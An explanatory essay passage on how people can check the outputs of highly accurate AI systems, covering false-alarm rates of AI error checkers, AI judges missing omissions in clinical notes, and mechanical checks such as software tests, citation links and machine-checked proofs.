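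False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using such models to check near-perfect AI. The models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of the unaltered controls, though some of these may have been real flaws that the journals had missed. Suppose a checker finds 96% of errors and wrongly flags 14% of correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs from an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, it would flag about 10 errors and 1,400 correct outputs. Fewer than one in 100 flags would be a real error, so the person sorting through them would still be looking for something rare.

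Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI systems and settings on them. He had made the errors harder after the models caught nearly all of a first set. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so different systems partly made up for each other's misses, whereas running the same model three times caught no additional errors. The 11 systems also produced about 3,600 comments, counting duplicates, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments that weren't about planted errors were justified.

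All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, one paper had been altered to remove the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader would want to know whether they had left out unfavourable results.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI judges that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They gave the judges pairs of notes that differed by one error and recorded how often the faulty note got the lower score. Across eight judge designs, this happened 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Different wording and voting did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

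The AI did better with a different procedure, in which it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both tended to miss the omission when the note still mentioned the deleted fact in another section.

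In 10,000 notes, of which 100 leave out something important, the first version would catch about 25 omissions, miss the other 75, and raise about 270 false alarms. Each flag names the fact that seems to be missing, so a person can check it by looking for that fact instead of reading the whole note. People may also help catch the omissions it misses, because the physicians who reviewed drafts of patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

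### Replacing the search with a mechanical check

If the facts are listed first, a checker can ask whether each one is included, rather than whether anything is missing. Software can sometimes answer these narrower questions by following fixed rules, and it is then as likely to catch the first error in ten million outputs as the first in ten.

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If a program should charge $90 for a $100 item with a 10% discount, a test of that case will detect any change that makes it charge $91. The test won't detect errors on inputs that nobody tried, such as a negative discount, or a mistake in the expected result itself. If the same AI misunderstands the discount rule and then writes both the program and the test, the program will pass the test, much as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty matched the GPS that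 supplied them.

Similarly, if an AI links each written claim to the exact passage meant to support it, software can confirm that the document exists and contains the passage. This catches invented court cases and altered quotations. A person or another AI still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim, which is much easier than judging the claim on its own. But the link doesn't show whether the source is right, whether a later ruling overturned it, or whether the AI ignored a conflicting source.

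Mathematics allows the strictest check. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the checker is sound, a reader doesn't have to look for gaps in the argument, even in a proof thousands of lines long. Programmers can use the same method to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do.

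People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. The proof is valid, but the specification omits the requirement that the result contain the original items, so a program that always returns an empty list would also meet it. Having AI models write the specification does not remove this problem, since in the experiment with formal descriptions, models sometimes made the same mistake even when they used different languages.

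Checking a specification is still a better job for a person than checking every output. If an organisation uses one specification for 10,000 outputs, spending 20 hours examining it works out to about 7 seconds per output. Reviewers can try to make the specification fail with strange examples, and they don't have to stay alert through thousands of correct results.

However, writing the specification may take more work than the task itself, and for many tasks nobody can write a complete one. Software can confirm that the dose in a doctor's letter matches the patient's record, but not that the doctor chose the right drug or that the patient will understand the warning. Someone still has to read the letter to catch such errors, and because mechanical checks remove the easier errors, that reader will see fewer reminders that the AI can be wrong.
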